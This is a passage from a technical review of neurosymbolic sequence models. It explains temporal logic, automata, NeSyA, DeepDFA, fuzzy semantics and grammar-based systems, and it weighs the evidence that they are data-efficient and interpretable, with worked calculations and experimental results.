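# Neurosymbolic sequence models: the evidence on data efficiency and interpretability

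## What a neurosymbolic sequence model is and what is claimed for it

A neurosymbolic sequence model combines a neural network with explicit rules about the order in which things may happen. The network recognises what is present in each piece of raw input, such as a video frame or a passage of text. A program then applies the rules to the network's output to compute an answer, such as whether a robot carried out its steps in a permitted order. Such rules are common in robotics, health care and business process management, but Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) argue in *DeepDFA* that neural networks are often trained without them. Advocates of neurosymbolic models claim that access to the rules lets a model learn from fewer labelled examples than an ordinary neural network needs, and that people can inspect how the model reached its answer.

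### A workshop with one rule

Suppose a camera records a workshop where workers cut, weld, inspect and package. The workshop has one rule, "do not package until inspection has been completed". *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) uses this example as an illustration and reports no experiment on it. Suppose also that each recording consists of short clips, each showing one activity. A supervisor has marked each recording "yes" if the workers followed the rule and "no" if they broke it, but nobody has noted which activity each clip shows.

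One way to automate the supervisor's job is to train an end-to-end network, a neural network that maps raw input directly to the answer without explicit rules. Typically, a convolutional network processes the images, and a recurrent network then carries a running summary from one clip to the next. The system has to learn both which visual differences matter and which sequences of activities are allowed, using only the yes-or-no marks. Four clips can show 256 different sequences, of which 136 follow the rule and 120 break it. With enough recordings, the network may well learn the rule, but its version will be spread across its numerical weights, and no part of it will necessarily correspond to "inspecting".

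A neurosymbolic model is given the rule from the start. Its neural perception module assigns each clip a probability for each of the four activities, and a program applies the rule to the result. Suppose a recording shows cutting, welding, packaging and inspecting, in that order, and the supervisor marked it "no". If the perception module mistakes the packaging clip for welding, the program computes "yes". Training sends the resulting error back through the rule, written in a form that allows this, to adjust the perception module. Over many recordings, the module can learn to tell packaging from inspecting even though nobody labeled the individual clips.

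*Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences* (Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo, 2023) compared the two designs on image sequences and gave a similar explanation for the difference. The neurosymbolic model had to learn only the visual features, because the rule supplied the temporal ones, while the end-to-end network had to learn both from the data.

A symbol, or concept, is a named discrete property used in the rules, such as "welding". Grounding is the mapping from raw input to symbols, for example from a clip full of sparks to "welding". Weak supervision is training in which only the final answer is labelled, as with the supervisor's marks. Label accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct, here the verdicts on whole recordings, and concept accuracy is the share of symbols that are correct, here the names of clips. A model can score differently on the two. *Symbol Grounding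 in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls the perception module a concept extractor and the part that applies the rules an inference layer.

### Traces, temporal logic and automata

The perception module turns a recording into a trace, which is a finite sequence of symbols such as ⟨cutting, welding, inspecting, packaging⟩. More generally, each step of a trace assigns true or false to every symbol, so several can be true at once, as when a dashboard camera shows a red light and a pedestrian in the same frame.

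Many researchers state rules about traces in linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, the subject of De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). The older linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes infinite sequences. LTLf applies the same operators to finite ones. The table gives the four most important operators, with examples evaluated at the first step of the trace above. The sign ¬ means "not".

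| Operator | When it holds at a step | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next, X a | There is a next step, and a holds there | X welding | True |
| Until, a U b | b holds now or later, and a holds at every step before that | ¬packaging U inspecting | True |
| Eventually, F a | a holds now or at some later step | F packaging | True |
| Always, G a | a holds now and at every later step | G ¬packaging | False |

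The workshop's rule is (¬packaging U inspecting) ∨ G ¬packaging, where ∨ means "or". The second half allows every trace in which nobody packages anything. It is needed because "until" requires an inspection to take place, yet a recording that ends after welding, before any inspection, breaks no rule. Specialists in business processes call this pattern "precedence". It belongs to Declare, a standard collection of patterns that researchers often use to test neurosymbolic models.

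A computer can check the same rule with a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace step by step and then accepts or rejects it. A DFA consists of an alphabet of symbols, a set of states, a starting state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. Three states are enough for the workshop rule. The machine starts in "waiting" and stays there after cutting or welding. From there, inspecting moves it to "cleared" and packaging moves it to "broken", and it never leaves either of those states. "Waiting" and "cleared" are accepting states. On the trace ⟨cutting, welding, packaging, inspecting⟩, the machine reaches "broken" at the third step and stays there after the inspection, so it rejects the trace.

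Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton. In the worst case the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though in practice it is often small. Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a two-state automaton can check that the number of inspections is even, which no LTLf formula can express.

### The simplest case: adding two digits

The same division of labour appears in a task that doesn't involve time. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) paired images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled each pair only with its sum. An image of a 3 and an image of a 5, for example, carry the label 8. They wrote addition into the system as a rule and left it to learn to recognise the digits. This task, MNIST addition, has since become a common first test for neurosymbolic models.

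A network can learn to read digits from the sums of pairs alone. A sum of 0 is possible only if both images show 0, and a sum of 18 only if both show 9. Once the perception module recognises 0, it can identify the 1 in any pair with the sum 1, and so on upwards. Most sums are less informative (six ordered pairs of digits add up to 5), but together they narrow the possibilities.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the system, compared it with a convolutional network that classified each pair directly as one of the 19 possible sums. The table shows average accuracy on new pairs.

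| Labelled pairs for training | DeepProbLog | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.20% | 93.46% |
| 3,000 | 92.18% | 78.32% |
| 300 | 67.19% | 23.64% |

The advantage is small when data are plentiful and large when they are scarce, although DeepProbLog's results at 300 pairs varied widely between runs (±25 points). According to the paper, the advantage arises because the convolutional network must learn a hundred combinations of digits, while the perception module must learn only ten digits. When the perception module was reused for adding two-digit numbers without further training, accuracy was 93.36%, compared with 60.85% for a convolutional network trained on 15,000 examples of that task. These are small networks from 2019. The task also suits the method unusually well because the addition rule is always true and fully determines the answer once the digits are known, which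 is the case for few rules about workshops or hospitals.

### From DNA to video

The idea is older than deep learning, and one of its first uses was on sequences. In 1990, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, turned roughly correct biological rules into a neural network and then trained it on examples. DNA data is already made of letters, so the network did not have to learn to map raw input to symbols. In 2018, DeepProbLog combined neural networks with a probabilistic logic programming language and extended the approach to raw images. Umili and De Giacomo (2022), in *Grounding LTLf specifications in images*, added rules about time, which they wrote as LTLf formulas and translated into automata. They learned the symbols from labels on whole sequences. Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024) wrote in *NeSyA* that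 little effort had yet gone into neurosymbolic systems for temporal problems.

### What "data-efficient" can mean

*Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, an April 2026 tutorial by Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, states the first claim in its usual form, that purely neural approaches often need large datasets for tasks that require recombining learned concepts, and that rules can supply some of the missing structure. Data efficiency in this sense means how few labelled examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. This measure is ambiguous because one might count several different things.

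Most comparisons measure data efficiency by the number of labels on final answers. Towell and Shavlik (1994) reported such results in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. To find promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, their network needed about 15 examples to come within five percentage points of its final error rate, while a standard network needed more than 50 to come that close to its own. To find splice junctions, where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages, it needed roughly a third as many examples as the standard network. With the largest training set, however, it did about two percentage points worse, perhaps because its rules were too limited. An advantage with 50 examples may therefore not last with 5,000.

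Labelling symbols takes more work than labelling whole sequences. With 500 recordings of 20 clips each, a supervisor who labels only whole recordings provides 500 labels, while one who names every clip provides 10,000. Weak supervision is meant to avoid this extra labelling, but it sometimes needs a few symbol labels to work well. One experiment in the 2019 DeepProbLog paper used images of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different", from which the system had to learn heads and tails. Without further labels, only 11% of 100 runs ended with the intended reading of the coins, and 56% found no solution. Adding ten images that also gave the side of one coin took little extra labelling and raised the share of intended readings to 92%.

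The count changes again if it includes pretraining data. A vision-language model, a large network trained on images together with text, may recognise welding without any examples from the workshop. It then needs no task labels of either kind, and the workshop's owner could reasonably call it efficient, even though it was pretrained on a vast amount of data from elsewhere. An end-to-end network can also start from a pretrained model, so a fair comparison should start both systems from the same one and report separately what went into its pretraining.

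None of these counts includes the work of writing the rule. For the workshop, that means writing one sentence, but Oneto and colleagues call curating larger bodies of knowledge labour-intensive. Some of the effort saved on labelling can therefore shift to the people who write the rules.

### What "interpretable" can mean

The second claim is that users can trace an answer back through the steps that produced it. Marconato and colleagues describe the benefit as being able to inspect both the predicted concepts and the symbolic inference that leads from them to the answer. A model can allow one kind of inspection without the other.

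The weakest claim is that a person can read the rule. This is true by construction when the rule is written by hand. A manager can check the three states of the workshop's automaton in a minute. An automaton with thousands of states is just as explicit, but a person can hardly read it.

Marconato and colleagues make interpretability depend on whether the symbols are correct, and with reason, since high label accuracy does not prove that the explanation is right. The workshop's rule treats cutting and welding alike, so a perception module that swapped the two names would still return every verdict correctly, but its explanation of any particular verdict would be partly false.

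In the most demanding sense, a model is interpretable if someone who sees its symbols and rule can predict its output and correct it when it is wrong. The design does make correction possible. If a clip plainly shows welding but is logged as "packaging", a supervisor can change that entry and run the rule again. A plain end-to-end network has no such entry to change.

Even when every step is visible, a reader can wrongly predict the model's verdict, because the perception module produces probabilities. Suppose three clips precede an inspection, and the module gives each a 70% chance of welding and a 30% chance of packaging. A reader who takes the most likely activity for each clip gets welding three times and expects the verdict "rule kept". But if the program treats the clips as independent, the chance that none of them shows packaging, and so that the rule was kept, is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7,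 or about 34%, and the model's verdict is "rule broken". Only experiments with people can establish how often readers make this mistake.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about where the rules and symbols should come from. Some build known rules into the model, as *DeepDFA* does, on the grounds that temporal knowledge often carries over from one domain to another, so a model needs to learn only the grounding for each new domain. Others prefer to learn the structure from data because they think complete and correct rules are extremely hard to write for most real tasks, as Towell and Shavlik argued as early as 1994. A third group adds programs to a pretrained model. In one variant, neurosymbolic prompting, the model supplies the symbols and a program does the reasoning, with no training on the task.

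## How a temporal rule is computed inside a trainable network

Gradient descent trains a neural network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a single number that measures the network's error, and then adjusting every weight slightly to lower it. An ordinary automaton doesn't provide a useful gradient because it outputs only "accept" or "reject", so most small changes in its input have no effect and the rest flip the output. Neurosymbolic sequence models therefore compute a number between 0 and 1 instead. This number is a probability in some systems and a degree of truth in others, and the choice strongly affects what the perception module learns.

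### A probability for every state

Manginas and colleagues built their system, NeSyA, on symbolic automata, whose transitions are labeled with logical formulas instead of the single symbols used in an ordinary automaton. Their running example is a driving rule that says if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the driver must not be going fast in the next frame. A frame can show any combination of the three symbols "tired", "blocked" and "fast".

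An automaton with three states is enough for this rule. It is "free" when the last frame imposed no restriction, "warned" when the last frame showed a tired driver or a blocked road, and "broken" once the driver has gone fast in the frame after a warning. It starts in "free", and both "free" and "warned" are accepting states. The table gives the formula on each transition, with ∧ for "and".

| From | To free | To warned | To broken |
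|---|---|---|---|
| Free | ¬tired ∧ ¬blocked | tired ∨ blocked | never |
| Warned | ¬fast ∧ ¬tired ∧ ¬blocked | ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ blocked) | fast |
| Broken | never | never | always |

Whatever a frame shows, exactly one formula in each row is true, so the automaton always has exactly one next state.

Suppose the perception module looks at the first frame and returns 0.8 for tired, 0.3 for blocked and 0.6 for fast. NeSyA now needs the probability of every formula in the table. It finds these by weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that satisfy a formula. The probability of a single combination is a product, with a factor p for each symbol that is true and 1 − p for each symbol that is false. Three combinations satisfy ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ blocked):

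- tired but not blocked: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224
- blocked but not tired: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024
- both: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096

They add up to 0.344, which is the chance that a "warned" automaton stays "warned" after this frame. Repeating the calculation for every cell gives a transition matrix, T(o₁). For the second frame, the perception module returns 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, which give T(o₂).

| From | T(o₁): free | T(o₁): warned | T(o₁): broken | T(o₂): free | T(o₂): warned | T(o₂): broken |
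|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Warned | 0.056 | 0.344 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.3 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

NeSyA keeps a vector α with the probability of being in each state and updates it once per frame:

α(t+1) = α(t) × T(o(t+1))

The vector starts at (1, 0, 0), because the automaton is certainly "free". After the first frame it is (0.14, 0.86, 0). After the second frame its entries are:

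- free: 0.14 × 0.03 + 0.86 × 0.021 = 0.022
- warned: 0.14 × 0.97 + 0.86 × 0.679 = 0.720
- broken: 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258

The model's answer is 0.742, the combined probability of the two accepting states. (The paper prints 0.023 for "free" and, in one place, 0.7179 for "warned". Both are errors, but its total is right.) We can check this total by calculating the probability that the driver breaks the rule. In two frames, that can happen only if the driver is tired or on a blocked road in the first and goes fast in the second. The probability of this is 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258, and 1 − 0.258 = 0.742.

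Manginas and colleagues prove that α equals the result of listing every possible trace, computing its probability and adding up the probabilities of the traces that end in each state. Two frames with three symbols allow 64 traces, and 30 frames allow more than 10²⁷, but the recursion needs only 30 vector-matrix multiplications for 30 frames. The result is exact only if symbols such as "blocked" and "fast" are independent given the frame, because NeSyA multiplies their probabilities.

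Weighted model counting can be slow, since the number of combinations doubles with every additional symbol. NeSyA does most of this work before training by compiling each formula into a circuit. The formula above becomes ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ (¬tired ∧ blocked)). The two sides of the "or" can never both be true, so the program can replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication, which gives 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.344. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but some formulas have only very large circuits.

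### From the label back to a frame

Training compares the acceptance probability P with the sequence's label using binary cross-entropy, a standard loss. The loss is −ln P if the label is "rule kept" and −ln(1 − P) if it is "rule broken". When P is 0.742, these losses are 0.30 and 1.35.

Every step from the perception module's outputs to P is an addition, subtraction or multiplication. These have simple derivatives, so standard software can calculate how the loss changes with each output. The table shows how fast the loss changes as each output rises when the two frames are labelled "rule broken".

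| Output of the perception module | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|
| Fast, second frame | −3.33 |
| Tired, first frame | −0.81 |
| Blocked, first frame | −0.23 |
| Fast, first frame; tired and blocked, second frame | 0 |

A negative slope means that raising the output lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes hardest to raise "fast" in the second frame, where the module gave only 0.3 to something that must have happened if the label is right. It pushes less strongly to raise "tired" and "blocked" in the first frame. The other three outputs don't affect the result for a two-frame sequence, so they get no correction. The same calculation then continues through the perception module and converts these slopes into changes to its weights. Because the module uses the same weights for every frame, correcting its output for one frame also changes its outputs for the others.

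The label is consistent with either a tired driver or a blocked road. Training pushes the module towards "tired" three and a half times as strongly as towards "blocked" because the module already scored "tired" higher. If "tired" is wrong, this example reinforces the mistake, and only other sequences can correct it.

Annotators sometimes label every step instead of the whole sequence. NeSyA can use these labels without changing the automaton, because it computes α after each frame. In an experiment on video of people meeting and moving around together, Manginas and colleagues summed the loss over all frames.

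### DeepDFA: the rule as frozen weights

A recurrent network computes its next state by multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights, and an automaton can work in the same way. In *DeepDFA*, Umili and colleagues use this to turn the automaton into a layer of the network. Each symbol has its own matrix, and each row of that matrix contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For the workshop rule, the "inspecting" matrix has a 1 in the cell that leads from "waiting" to "cleared", and the "packaging" matrix has a 1 in the cell from "waiting" to "broken". The matrices for cutting and welding leave every state unchanged.

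If the perception module were certain of a symbol, DeepDFA would simply apply that symbol's matrix. Usually it is uncertain, so DeepDFA works out the next state for every symbol and averages the results, weighted by the symbols' probabilities. Suppose the module gives these figures for two clips:

| Clip | Inspecting | Packaging | Cutting or welding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
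| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The automaton starts in "waiting". After the first clip, the probabilities of "waiting", "cleared" and "broken" are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The second clip moves half of the 0.3 in "waiting" to "broken" and a fifth of it to "cleared", which leaves 0.09, 0.36 and 0.55. The probability that the workers kept the rule is therefore 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

The entries of the matrices are ordinary network weights. To build in a known rule, a developer sets them to the rule's ones and zeros and freezes them, so the training signal passes through the matrices to the perception network without changing them. A developer can also leave them unfrozen so that the system learns the automaton from data. DeepDFA normally passes its weights through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities, with a "temperature" that controls how sharp the result is. According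 to the paper, the softmax makes no difference to the predictions when the rule is known. At a temperature of 1, however, it would turn the row (1, 0, 0) into about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), a much less definite rule, so a developer has to leave the softmax out or set the temperature close to zero.

DeepDFA can also assign each state one of several outputs, whereas an ordinary automaton only accepts or rejects. The loss is then the cross-entropy between the last output and the label.

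Both NeSyA and DeepDFA compute probabilities, and the better choice depends on what a step of the trace can contain. DeepDFA assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each step, which suits a workshop where every clip shows one activity. If several symbols can be true together, DeepDFA needs a separate matrix for every combination, which means eight matrices for the driving example and 1,024 for ten symbols. Umili and colleagues point out that many combinations never occur and that a developer can drop them. NeSyA doesn't need to list the combinations because it puts formulas on the transitions. However, it assumes that symbols are independent, so it would give some probability to a workshop clip showing both welding and packaging unless the developer specified that the activities exclude one another.

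### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and computes the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts alone. This takes little compute because the program never has to list combinations of truth values. Three ways of defining "and" and "or" on these values are common in this field, and all three are used with "not a" defined as 1 − a.

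| Semantics | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a + b, but at most 1 |

The three agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1, but they can differ widely for values in between. The next table compares them with the exact probability for a symbol b whose value is 0.4. The first row covers three independent steps, with b at 0.4 in each, and the other rows cover a single step.

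| Statement | Exact probability | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually b, over three steps | 0.784 | 0.4 | 0.784 | 1 |
| b and b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| b or not b | 1 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 1 |

None of the three semantics matches probability in every row. Product semantics matches it when the parts of a statement are independent, as b is from one step to the next, but fails on "b and b" because it multiplies two mentions of the same fact as if they were separate pieces of evidence. Gödel semantics gets "b and b" right but doesn't account for the growing chance that b has occurred at least once as steps pass. With b at 0.4, the value of "eventually b" is 0.4 after three steps and still 0.4 after three hundred.

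*Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences*, by Umili and colleagues, applies Product semantics to an automaton, a method that Manginas and colleagues call FuzzyA. A state's new value is an "or" over all the routes into it, and each route is an "and" of the previous state's value and the value of the formula on the transition. In the driving example, the automaton can be "warned" after the second frame by coming from "free" (0.136) or by staying in "warned" (0.584). It cannot have been in both states, so the exact probability is the sum, 0.720. The Product "or" subtracts an overlap that cannot exist and returns 0.640. Combining the two accepting states with another "or" gives 0.648 for the whole sequence, whereas NeSyA computes 0.742. The value for "broken" is still 0.258, so the accepting and rejecting values no longer add up to 1.

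In the original FuzzyA, the loss was 1 minus the value of the correct output. A later version, from the code of the LTLZinc benchmark, rescales the state values to sum to 1 at every step and uses a cross-entropy loss. Andreoni and colleagues compared the two versions in *Time to Reason*. On digit images with four classes and one set of rules, concept accuracy was 44.5% for the original and 97.4% for the later version. Across their tests, most of the difference came from the loss. Poor results for the original FuzzyA are therefore weak evidence against fuzzy automata in general.

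### Fuzzy logic without an automaton

An LTLf formula can be much shorter than its automaton, so some researchers evaluate the formula directly. *T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) did this with Gödel semantics, and *Time to Reason* extended the approach to all three semantics in a system called ∂LTLf.

The key step is a recursive reading of "until". The formula a U b holds now if b holds now, or if a holds now and a U b holds at the next step. Writing v(i) for its value at step i, this becomes

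v(i) = b(i) or (a(i) and v(i+1))

where "and" and "or" stand for the chosen semantics. The program starts at the last step, where the value is simply b, and works backwards to the first. "Eventually b" needs only an "or" over all the steps, and "always b" only an "and". The value of the whole formula at the first step is the model's answer, and a value of at least 0.5 counts as "rule kept".

Unlike automata, this method can give different values for two ways of writing the same rule. The workshop rule joins an "until" and an "always" with "or", but in ordinary logic the single operator "weak until" expresses the same rule. The table shows the values of both versions for the two workshop clips from the DeepDFA example, where the exact probability is 0.45.

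| How the rule is written | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Until" or "always" | 0.5 | 0.569 | 0.4 |
| "Weak until" | 0.5 | 0.552 | 0.6 |

Under Łukasiewicz semantics, whether the rule counts as kept or broken depends on how it is worded. Product semantics gives the two wordings slightly different values, but both lead to "rule kept" where the exact probability favours "rule broken". *Time to Reason* shows that only Gödel semantics preserves all the standard LTLf equivalences. T-ILR uses Gödel semantics partly for this reason, since it lets a developer rewrite a rule in an equivalent form without changing its value.

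Which steps receive a gradient matters more in training. For "always b" over ten steps with the label "rule kept", Product semantics gives every step a correction, because every step affects the value. Gödel semantics corrects only the step with the smallest value. Łukasiewicz semantics corrects no step unless the average value exceeds 0.9, which holds for one in 3.6 million of the possible inputs. Early in training, when the perception module's outputs are still mid-range, the Łukasiewicz value of "always b" is therefore almost certain to be 0, and its gradient is also 0. "Eventually b" has the opposite problem under Łukasiewicz semantics, because its value stays at 1 once the step values sum to more than 1. Three steps at 0.4 are enough to reach that limit, and the label "rule broken" then produces no correction.

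The effect on learning was large. Andreoni and colleagues trained ∂LTLf on sequences of two to ten steps, with three images of digits or clothes per step. The only label was whether the whole sequence satisfied the rule. They made the rules harder by combining up to four patterns, each of which added two more classes of image. The table shows concept accuracy averaged over four combinations of rules and images, with ten runs of each.

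| Classes of image | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 62.2% | 64.0% |
| 6 | 93.3% | 32.1% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 89.2% | 19.9% | 37.6% |

With eight classes, label accuracy was 96.0% for Product, 87.7% for Łukasiewicz and 86.2% for Gödel. Although the Gödel semantics has the tidiest logic of the three, it trained the network worst. That network got most labels right but identified only one image in five correctly.

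T-ILR also adds the label to the formula as a symbol y, rather than just reading off the formula's value. The combined statement is "if the sequence keeps the rule then y, and if it breaks the rule then not y". T-ILR first sets y to 0, then looks for the smallest change to all the values that makes this statement fully true. An exact search would be too hard, so an extra layer works through the statement one connective at a time, using a ready-made formula for the smallest change at each. Training compares the adjusted y with the true label. Such ready-made formulas exist for Gödel semantics but, apart from special cases, not for Product semantics, which is the other reason T-ILR uses Gödel. The extra layer seems to contribute little on this task, since T-ILR and ∂LTLf with Gödel semantics had the same accuracy, to the last printed digit, in every test in *Time to Reason*.

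Product semantics without an automaton is thus faster but inexact, and its values depend on how the developer writes the rule. Its accuracy was still close to NeSyA's on most of the benchmark's tasks. One likely reason is that a well-trained perception module returns values near 0 or 1, where fuzzy logic and probability agree. Automata are better suited to live monitoring because they read forwards and have a current state after every frame, while the backward recursion has to start again whenever a new frame arrives.

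### Rules that no finite automaton can hold

An automaton's only memory is the state it is in. Suppose a workshop must cut some number of parts, then weld the same number, then inspect the same number. No finite automaton can check this for batches of every size, because a large enough batch outruns its supply of states. (If no recording exceeds 20 clips, an automaton can do it, but it needs a separate state for each count that it has to remember.)

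A grammar can express the temporal rule directly. It produces sequences by applying rewriting rules, each of which replaces a placeholder with symbols, further placeholders or both. In a definite clause grammar, the placeholders also carry arguments. A rule that rewrites "batch" as cuts(n), welds(n), inspections(n) makes the three counts equal because they share the number n. *DeepStochLog* (Winters, Marra and colleagues, 2021) combines such grammars with neural networks, which supply the probabilities of some of the rewriting rules.

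Their example is a grammar for sums. An expression with the value N is either a single digit N or a shorter expression, a plus sign and a digit that together make N, and each option has a probability of 0.5. A neural rule links each digit to an image, with the probability that a classifier assigns. Suppose the input is two images with a plus sign between them, and the question is how likely the grammar is to produce it with the value 1. Only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 are possible. If the classifier gives the first image 0.9 for "0" and 0.05 for "1", and the second 0.1 for "0" and 0.8 for "1", the two derivations have these probabilities:

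- 0 + 1: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18
- 1 + 0: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001

The answer is their sum, about 0.181. It is low because the grammar assigns most of its probability to expressions of other lengths. As in NeSyA, the calculation is a circuit of multiplications and additions, so the training signal can pass back through it to the classifier. DeepStochLog also stores the result of every sub-problem, so it doesn't repeat work that many derivations share.

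Some derivations fail partway because their arguments do not match, and their probability is lost, so the probabilities of all sequences can add up to less than 1. Winters and colleagues accept this because rescaling takes a lot of computation and users often need only the most likely derivation. *DeepProofLog* (2025) points out that the system is also restricted to expanding the leftmost unfinished part of a derivation, so it cannot use the rest to make a better choice.

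*Valid Text-to-SQL Generation with Unification-based DeepStochLog* (2025) applies the method to turning plain-language questions into database queries. Arguments let the grammar require, for example, that a column belong to the table named in the query. For rules that an automaton can express, this extra power does not improve accuracy. Manginas and colleagues report that NeSyA and DeepStochLog give the same results on the same input, but DeepStochLog is far slower.

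Automata also cannot directly represent objects and the relations between them. To express the rule "no two workers may weld within two metres of each other", an automaton needs a separate symbol for every pair of workers, which means 45 symbols for ten workers and a new automaton when an eleventh arrives. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (2024) extends hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unobserved states generates the observations. In the relational version, logical rules connect the symbols within a state and from one state to the next, and neural networks can supply any of the probabilities. These rules can refer to "any two workers" without listing every pair.

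These models can also generate sequences. In one of the paper's examples, the model is given only the first image and uses the transition rules to project what follows. NeSyA cannot do this, because it computes states from observations and does not model how the observations arise. However, Manginas and colleagues describe an early version of these models, which mixes discrete symbols with continuous quantities, as very expressive but dependent on approximate inference, whereas NeSyA computes its probabilities exactly.

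## The case for building known rules into the model

NeSyA and ∂LTLf work only if somebody supplies the rule. Advocates of this design consider this reasonable because people often know the rule before they collect any data. For example, a workshop has a safety manual, a hospital has treatment guidelines, and the rules of addition don't have to be learned from examples.

Prominent advocates include the computer scientists Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb, who were already writing in 2003 about neural networks that reason about time. Luc De Raedt's group at KU Leuven in Belgium built DeepProbLog. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is known for his criticism of large language models. In November 2025, 23 researchers, including d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to plan practical uses of neurosymbolic AI.

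Proponents give four arguments for building known rules into a model. A model that already has a rule does not need to learn it from examples. The rule also holds for sequences longer than any in the training data and for combinations that never occurred there. Labels on whole sequences take little work to produce and can replace labels on every symbol. People can also read a written rule and change it.

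Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) write in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that adding knowledge can bring "substantial improvements in data efficiency" over purely neural systems. In *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen report that one working group at a seminar put data efficiency first in its list of promises. Another group held that "a little logic goes a long way", because many real problems need only a few light constraints. This was its answer to the objection that complete rules are too hard to write.

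### How many examples a rule is worth

Learning theory can quantify the first argument. An automaton with three states, a fixed starting state and two symbols has six transitions, each of which can lead to any of the three states. Each state either accepts or rejects, so there are 3⁶ × 2³ = 5,832 possible automata.

Suppose a learner sees traces with correct labels and picks any automaton that agrees with all of them. An automaton that is wrong on more than 5% of traces has at most a 95% chance of agreeing with one random trace, and so at most a 0.95^m chance of agreeing with m of them. This is less than e^(−0.05m). The chance that any bad automaton survives is therefore below 5,832 × e^(−0.05m), and it falls to 5% when

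m = (ln 5,832 + ln 20) / 0.05 ≈ 234

So 234 labelled traces are enough for 95% confidence that the error is at most 5%. The same formula gives figures for larger automata.

| Automaton | Possible automata | Traces that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 2 symbols | 5,832 | 234 |
| 3 states, 4 symbols (the workshop) | 4.3 million | 366 |
| 10 states, 10 symbols | about 10¹⁰³ | 4,804 |

Supplying the workshop's rule would thus save at most a few hundred labels, though a larger rule could save thousands. Supplying the rule would also remove the need to search for an automaton that fits the data. The formula does not account for this search, which can take far too long when there are 10¹⁰³ candidates.

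These figures apply only if the learner observes the symbols directly. With video, it has to learn the grounding and the rule together, so the formula needs another term for all the possible perception modules. The digit network in DeepProbLog has about 44,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, the formula gives a requirement of 19.5 million examples, of which the three-state rule accounts for only 173. Networks of this size learn from far less data in practice, so the formula's estimate is much too high to show how much a rule helps here.

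A rule can also make each label more informative about the symbols, as the addition rule does for sums of digits. This count doesn't include that benefit, and experiments are needed to measure it.

### The early experiments

The best-known early evidence was that DeepProbLog outperformed a plain convolutional network at adding single digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) found a wider gap when they trained both systems to add two-digit numbers.

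| Labelled sums for training | DeepProbLog | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 95.16% | 60.85% |
| 1,500 | 87.21% | 1.34% |
| 150 | 72.73% | 0.80% |

With 1,500 examples or fewer, the convolutional network did little better than guessing among the 199 possible sums. The rule also made training more tolerant of wrong labels. When the researchers replaced 60% of the labels on single-digit sums with random numbers, DeepProbLog still reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for the network.

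However, part of DeepProbLog's advantage in the original 2018 comparison came from the design of the plain network it was compared with, rather than from that network's lack of the rule. The plain network received the two images joined together. Manhaeve and colleagues also tried a network that applied the same convolutional layers to each image separately. It learned faster and scored higher than the first network, but still scored below DeepProbLog.

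In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019), Mao, Gan and colleagues tested the idea on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions such as "How many cubes are behind the sphere?" Their system detects the objects in a scene, translates the question into a small program, such as "find the sphere, find what is behind it, keep the cubes, count", and runs the program on the detected objects. It learned the visual meaning of words such as "cube" and "red", and how to translate questions into programs, from questions and answers alone. The researchers wrote the basic operations, such as filtering and counting, by hand.

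They compared it with MAC, a network that answers questions by repeatedly shifting its attention over the image, and with TbD, which assembles a network from modules and was trained on 700,000 annotated programs. They also gave MAC and TbD the outlines of the objects.

| Model | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy with 10% |
|---|---|---|
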